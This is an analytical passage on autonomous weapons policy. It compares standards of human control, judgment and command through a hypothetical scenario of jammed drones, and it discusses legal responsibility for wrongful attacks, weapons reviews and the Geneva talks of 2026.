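The signs of what the revision will contain are mixed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum contained much more continuity than change. Senator Gallego (2026) was less confident and asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a revision shortened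 testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine gives Gallego some reason for concern. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a revision officials approved in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and a possible need for completely autonomous systems because of the speed of future war. These forecasts appear in a chapter on the future and do not authorise any weapon, but they suggest that some planners expect the human role to shrink.

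In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. But CNAS found no such requirement in the 2012 version, and the 2023 definition of an autonomous weapon covers systems that need no operator after activation. If the new version did require a human in the loop, it would be stricter than the one it replaced.

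### Six drones lose contact

Suppose a captain sends six armed drones to search a valley for enemy tanks. The drones may attack only tanks, only inside the valley and never within 300 metres of its one village, and they must return after 45 minutes. The captain watches their video and can cancel any attack. After ten minutes, jamming cuts every link. Fifteen minutes later, one drone finds a tank in the open, while another sees a tank that has just driven 200 metres out of the valley. May the drones attack either tank?

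| Standard | Tank inside the valley | Tank 200 metres outside |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | **No.** Nobody can see the attack or stop it. | **No**, for the same reason. |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | **Yes**, if the captain had good grounds for the limits. | **No.** The captain's judgment covered only the valley. |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | **Depends.** Probably yes in an empty valley, and no if civilians use its road. | **Probably no.** Nobody has assessed that context. |
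| Meaningful human command | **Yes.** The attack serves the captain's intent and respects the limits. | **Possibly.** A subordinate may stretch a limit to achieve the aim. |

Whether the captain has control depends on how strictly one defines it. The NATO team whose work Boardman and McNeish describe counts limits set in advance as a form of control. Boardman and McNeish add that the person setting them must allow for the legal and ethical problems that could arise. By that definition, the captain might keep meaningful control of the drones in the valley even without a link, but only after considering, for example, what the drones should do if a bus stopped beside a tank. The captain's orders do not cover that case, though a rule against attacking when any other vehicle is within 100 metres would help.

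The American standard allows the drones more freedom inside the valley but strictly limits them to it. As Deveraux reads the directive, a weapon that cannot complete its mission within its limits must get new guidance from an operator. If it can't get any, it must destroy itself or return to base. Deveraux points out that this burdens units that expect jamming. It also means the captain knows where the drones will not attack, even without a link.

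The UN phrase gives the least guidance, because two governments could apply it in good faith to the same situation and disagree. Diplomats probably like it partly because it allows for such disagreement.

The "possibly" in the last row comes from a fictional example by Hepworth and colleagues. A commander sends an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital and tells it to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle's message asking for guidance fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it afterwards.

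On a 40-minute journey, the difference between 5% and 7% is 48 seconds, and nobody would want the vehicle to wait beside the tree while its passenger bled. But the same freedom would let a drone follow a tank out of the valley, perhaps towards a town the captain had deliberately excluded. Hepworth and colleagues don't discuss such an attack, but they intend the concept to cover weapons. An order could solve the problem by separating limits the machine may exceed, such as those on its route, from limits it may never exceed, such as those on the area and the types of target. Applying the approach would then lead to the same verdict as the American standard in both columns.

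### Whether control means micromanagement

Hepworth and colleagues argue that meaningful human control assumes a machine with little autonomy and an operator who micromanages it. Armies want autonomy so that machines can act without constant direction. If an operator must watch each action and be ready to step in, the machine needs a continuous link, which an enemy can jam, and it loses time whenever it waits for an answer. Control therefore either fails when the fighting is hardest or removes the benefit of autonomy. Command avoids both problems because the commander makes the important decisions beforehand and the machine carries them out.

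This is a good argument against the strictest form of control, such as steering six drones by hand. But Hepworth and colleagues themselves write that control need not go as far as remote steering. A captain who watches six video feeds and cancels one attack in 45 minutes is not micromanaging. This looser form of control, with limits set in advance, is already close to what they call command.

Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command: establishing intent, assigning roles, setting rules, and monitoring the situation and progress. The captain could no longer do the fourth when the link failed. A human subordinate who is out of contact can make up for much of this by using their own judgment. A lieutenant who saw refugees enter the valley would call off the attack even without an order about refugees. A drone would do so only if its developers or the captain had prepared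 it for something similar.

### Principles of command that a machine cannot meet

In a 2020 study, Bunker assessed which principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He judged that risk acceptance could apply fully, that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative could apply in part, and that mutual trust could not apply. Hepworth and colleagues start from this study and raise the four partial ratings to "yes", with some qualifications, but leave mutual trust at "no".

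Their main support for the revision is a story about a fictional ground vehicle that understands its orders. The story explains what they mean but doesn't show that a real machine could do it. They acknowledge that research on shared understanding has measured only the human side, and that nobody has properly defined the machine's side. The language-model agents of 2026 make part of the revision more believable because they can turn a spoken order into a plan and repeat it back for correction, but recognising that a tank crew is trying to surrender is much harder than planning a route to a hospital.

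Trust between a commander and a machine is one-sided because the machine cannot trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues think the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough within defined limits, and it probably is for the evacuation. In an army, however, mutual trust also makes subordinates willing to admit mistakes or to object that an order is unlawful. Engineers can partly replace this by making a machine report its faults and refuse certain targets, but only for faults and targets they foresaw.

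Responsibility is a larger difficulty. Mission command gives subordinates responsibility along with the authority to decide, and a court can try a lieutenant who attacks the wrong village. A drone can receive the authority, but all the responsibility stays with people who may have known nothing about the particular attack. Even risk acceptance, which both studies allow to machines, means less than it does for a soldier, because a machine can calculate a risk but has nothing to lose.

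Hepworth and colleagues suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank to indicate which missions they are fit for, though they stress that this is not meant to humanise them. A certificate would serve the same purpose with less risk of confusion. Their own example illustrates this risk. A supply vehicle keeps following the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in its programming, and soldiers could easily mistake this for affection.

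### Judgment across the whole engagement

Deveraux, writing for the US Army War College, argues that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it a mission, and choose when and where to use it. Deveraux therefore thinks the Pentagon should define appropriate human judgment by what people must do across the whole engagement, most of it before launch, rather than by what an operator can do after activating the weapon.

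- *Certification*: operators would earn a formal qualification by passing academic tests and simulated missions, and one organisation would be in charge of doctrine and training.
- *Authority*: policy would state which level of command may release which weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that hunt deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones.
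- *Restrictions*: planners would complete a checklist covering flight paths, attack areas, permitted targets and how long the weapon may go without human contact. Policy could also forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones.
- *Accountability*: units would investigate unintended attacks with expert help and record them in a shared database, as the military already does for aviation accidents.

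These requirements would have helped the captain. If the checklist had allowed at most ten minutes without contact, the drones would have turned back at minute 20, five minutes before one found the tank. The captain might regret losing the target, but nobody would have to argue afterwards about what "appropriate" meant.

The claim that a human is always in the loop is much less useful. Deveraux wants to redefine the loop so broadly that no weapon could ever be outside human control. Under this definition, a drone that destroys everything it finds in a city is under human control because people built and launched it. A standard for human control must be one that a weapon can fail. The four requirements meet this condition without the redefinition, since an uncertified operator or an unauthorised launch would violate them.

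Deveraux also relies on a principle from Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. Work considers human judgment sufficient if the weapon's use follows directly from someone's deliberate choice to make a lawful attack. The word "directly" is the difficulty here, because the captain decided to attack tanks in a valley, and the connection between that decision and any particular explosion weakens with every minute in which the scene there can change.

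### Who answers for a wrongful attack

One of the six drones might mistake a tractor for a tank and kill the farmer. De Boisboissel divides responsibility among designers, leaders and operators. Designers should restrict a machine to the uses and surroundings they built it for, and ensure it can shut itself down when its software detects an unexpected danger. Leaders should train with the machine, plan its mission and define its rules of engagement. Before activating the machine, operators should ask whether its use is appropriate and whether an armed response would be proportionate.

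Who is at fault for the farmer's death therefore depends on what went wrong. If the developers never tested the software on farm machinery, they are mainly at fault. If they tested it and warned that it confused tractors with tanks, the captain is at fault for sending the drones over farmland. An operator who loaded an old map might share the blame. The scheme is useful because it gives each person duties they can perform. It is weaker in cases where everyone performed their duties reasonably well and the farmer still died.

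The *state* is still responsible for what its armed forces do. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the law must pay compensation if the case demands it, even if no individual is found guilty. But an honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the law, and the farmer's family would have few ways to force a foreign government to pay.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but the captain meant to attack a tank. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, although some other tribunals have accepted recklessness. A captain who knew that the software often confused tractors with tanks would be easier to convict than one who had the manufacturer's assurance that it didn't.

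A court can also convict a superior for crimes committed by subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes committed by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Applying this rule to drones would require treating the captain as the superior and the drone as the subordinate.

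In *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*, Alessandra Spadaro rejects treating a drone as a subordinate under the rule of command responsibility, and the wording of the rule supports her objection. The rule requires a crime by someone else, and a drone cannot commit a crime, form an intention or be punished. A captain who launches drones is attacking with a weapon, as a gunner does, and should answer for that attack directly. Treating the drone as a subordinate could even help the captain, because it would shift the question from what the captain attacked to how well the captain supervised.

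Superior responsibility still applies to the people in a mixed team. If a colonel knows that a captain keeps sending drones over villages with no limits on their targets, and does nothing to stop the captain, the colonel may be liable for the captain's crimes. Superior responsibility is also a reason for caution about meaningful human command. Hepworth and colleagues write of a "subordinate (human or machine)", and this wording could cause legal confusion in court, though it is harmless in a planning manual.

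### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person closest to an automated system who takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, but here the person protects the system and the organisation behind it. Boardman and McNeish connect this with "nominal human control", a term from the UN talks for cases where an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy, and those people lack the time, understanding or ability to change what the system does.

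An investigator looking for the last human decision in the 2003 Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 would find the tactical director's order, but other people had chosen the automatic mode, trained the crews and designed the controls.

Suppose software proposes 50 targets a day to an officer at a headquarters, who approves or rejects each one, and 4% of them, or two a day, are wrong. If the officer catches 80% of the errors, 0.4 wrong targets a day still get through, or 12 in a month. The officer will have approved all 12, but anyone who knew the two rates could have predicted that total. The main decision was therefore to run that software at that pace, and blaming the officer for each mistake would treat the results of that policy as personal failures.

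Human-machine teaming can close the responsibility gap or hide it. It closes the gap when the person could have known that a target was wrong and could have stopped the attack, because that person can then fairly be blamed. It hides the gap when the person had only a few seconds and the same faulty data as the software, because the report can then name someone who had little chance to prevent the error. Full delegation at least makes it clear that responsibility lies with whoever chose to use the weapon.

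Hepworth and colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap, arguing that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon, so a chain of responsibility always exists. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues instead that existing law governs human decisions and fails to capture autonomous killing, so new rules must reach beyond individual intent. These arguments partly concern different kinds of responsibility. Somebody always has to explain an attack, pay compensation or change the procedure, but there may be nobody who intended the wrong or was careless enough to deserve prison, as in many accidents with ordinary weapons. AI makes such cases more common if it spreads one decision over more people, each of whom contributes less.

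A force can reduce the problem by recording, before a mission, who accepted the software's error rate, who set the limits and who could stop an attack. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI tools rests with the operator and the chain of command. That principle is right, provided investigators also examine the decisions of those above the operator.

### What a weapons review must test

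Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can study a rifle or a shell largely on its own, but the number of wrongful attacks by a human-machine team also depends on the person.

Suppose 5% of a system's proposed targets are wrong. If a rested reviewer catches 80% of these errors, 1% of the proposals end in wrongful attacks. If a tired reviewer catches only 40%, 3% do. The danger to civilians triples, though the weapon's hardware and software are unchanged. A weapons review would miss this if it tested only the machine or used the manufacturer's best engineers as operators.

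Reviewers should test the whole team, using ordinary soldiers with the training real crews will get, and plant errors to see how many the soldiers catch. They should test it with jammed links, several simultaneous alerts and tired crews, and check whether a crew's refusal stops the weapon in time. Directive 3000.09 already requires testers to show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, so extending that requirement to the crew would be a modest step.

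Testing how often a human-machine team makes wrongful attacks is slow. Testers would need about 300 trials in a row without a wrongful attack to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, because a team with a 1% rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without one. Testing separately with a working communications link, a jammed link and a tired crew would take about 900 trials. These would need to be spread over many crews, because 900 trials with the same two soldiers would mostly show how those two perform. A major software update could require testers to start again.

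The approval should also state the conditions it depends on, such as one trained operator for every two machines and at least 30 seconds per decision. A unit that later gives one operator six machines is in effect using a weapon that nobody has reviewed. Boardman and McNeish similarly call for a new assessment whenever a force connects separate systems, because the combination may behave in ways that none of its parts did.

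It is also unclear what counts as part of a weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software-driven kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. If so, a platform such as Maven would need a review even though it contains no explosives. A review seems sensible for software that ranks or identifies targets, because its mistakes can kill people as surely as a faulty fuse can. It would be excessive for every map and database a headquarters uses.

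American policy is moving towards faster reviews, at least for defence against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memo of September 28, 2026 calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be finished within ten days of reviewers receiving the information they need. Equipment that is not a weapon, such as a passive sensor, will avoid extensive review. Ten days may be enough to read good test results but not to produce them, though slow approval also leads to deaths when enemy drones are attacking every night. The exemption for sensors is more worrying, because an operator may shoot down a small civilian aircraft that a sensor has labelled a drone.

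### The Geneva decision of November 2026

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In September 2026, they agreed on basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) reports that the group of experts also agreed on elements of a possible agreement, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding.

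The treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, also left this undecided, giving states two more years to develop rules and leaving them free to propose binding or non-binding ones. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had pushed to adopt binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Because the convention works by consensus, a few states can block what most others want. The International Committee of the Red Cross had asked for a draft of binding rules within a year.

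The Red Cross also wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict their other targets to military objectives. These limits would settle some of the hardest cases, since a drone that may attack only tanks doesn't have to recognise a surrendering infantryman. They would not have saved the farmer on the tractor, because a drone can still mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

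The human role is likely to be as hard to agree on as the legal form. According to Deveraux, Russia argued in 2024 that phrases such as "meaningful human control" have no general relation to law and only politicise the discussion. If the final text uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" without further detail, governments that would give opposite answers about the captain's drones could all sign it. The text would be more useful if it named a few things that a state must be able to show after an attack, such as who set the weapon's limits, how long it could operate without contact, and whether anyone could have stopped it.
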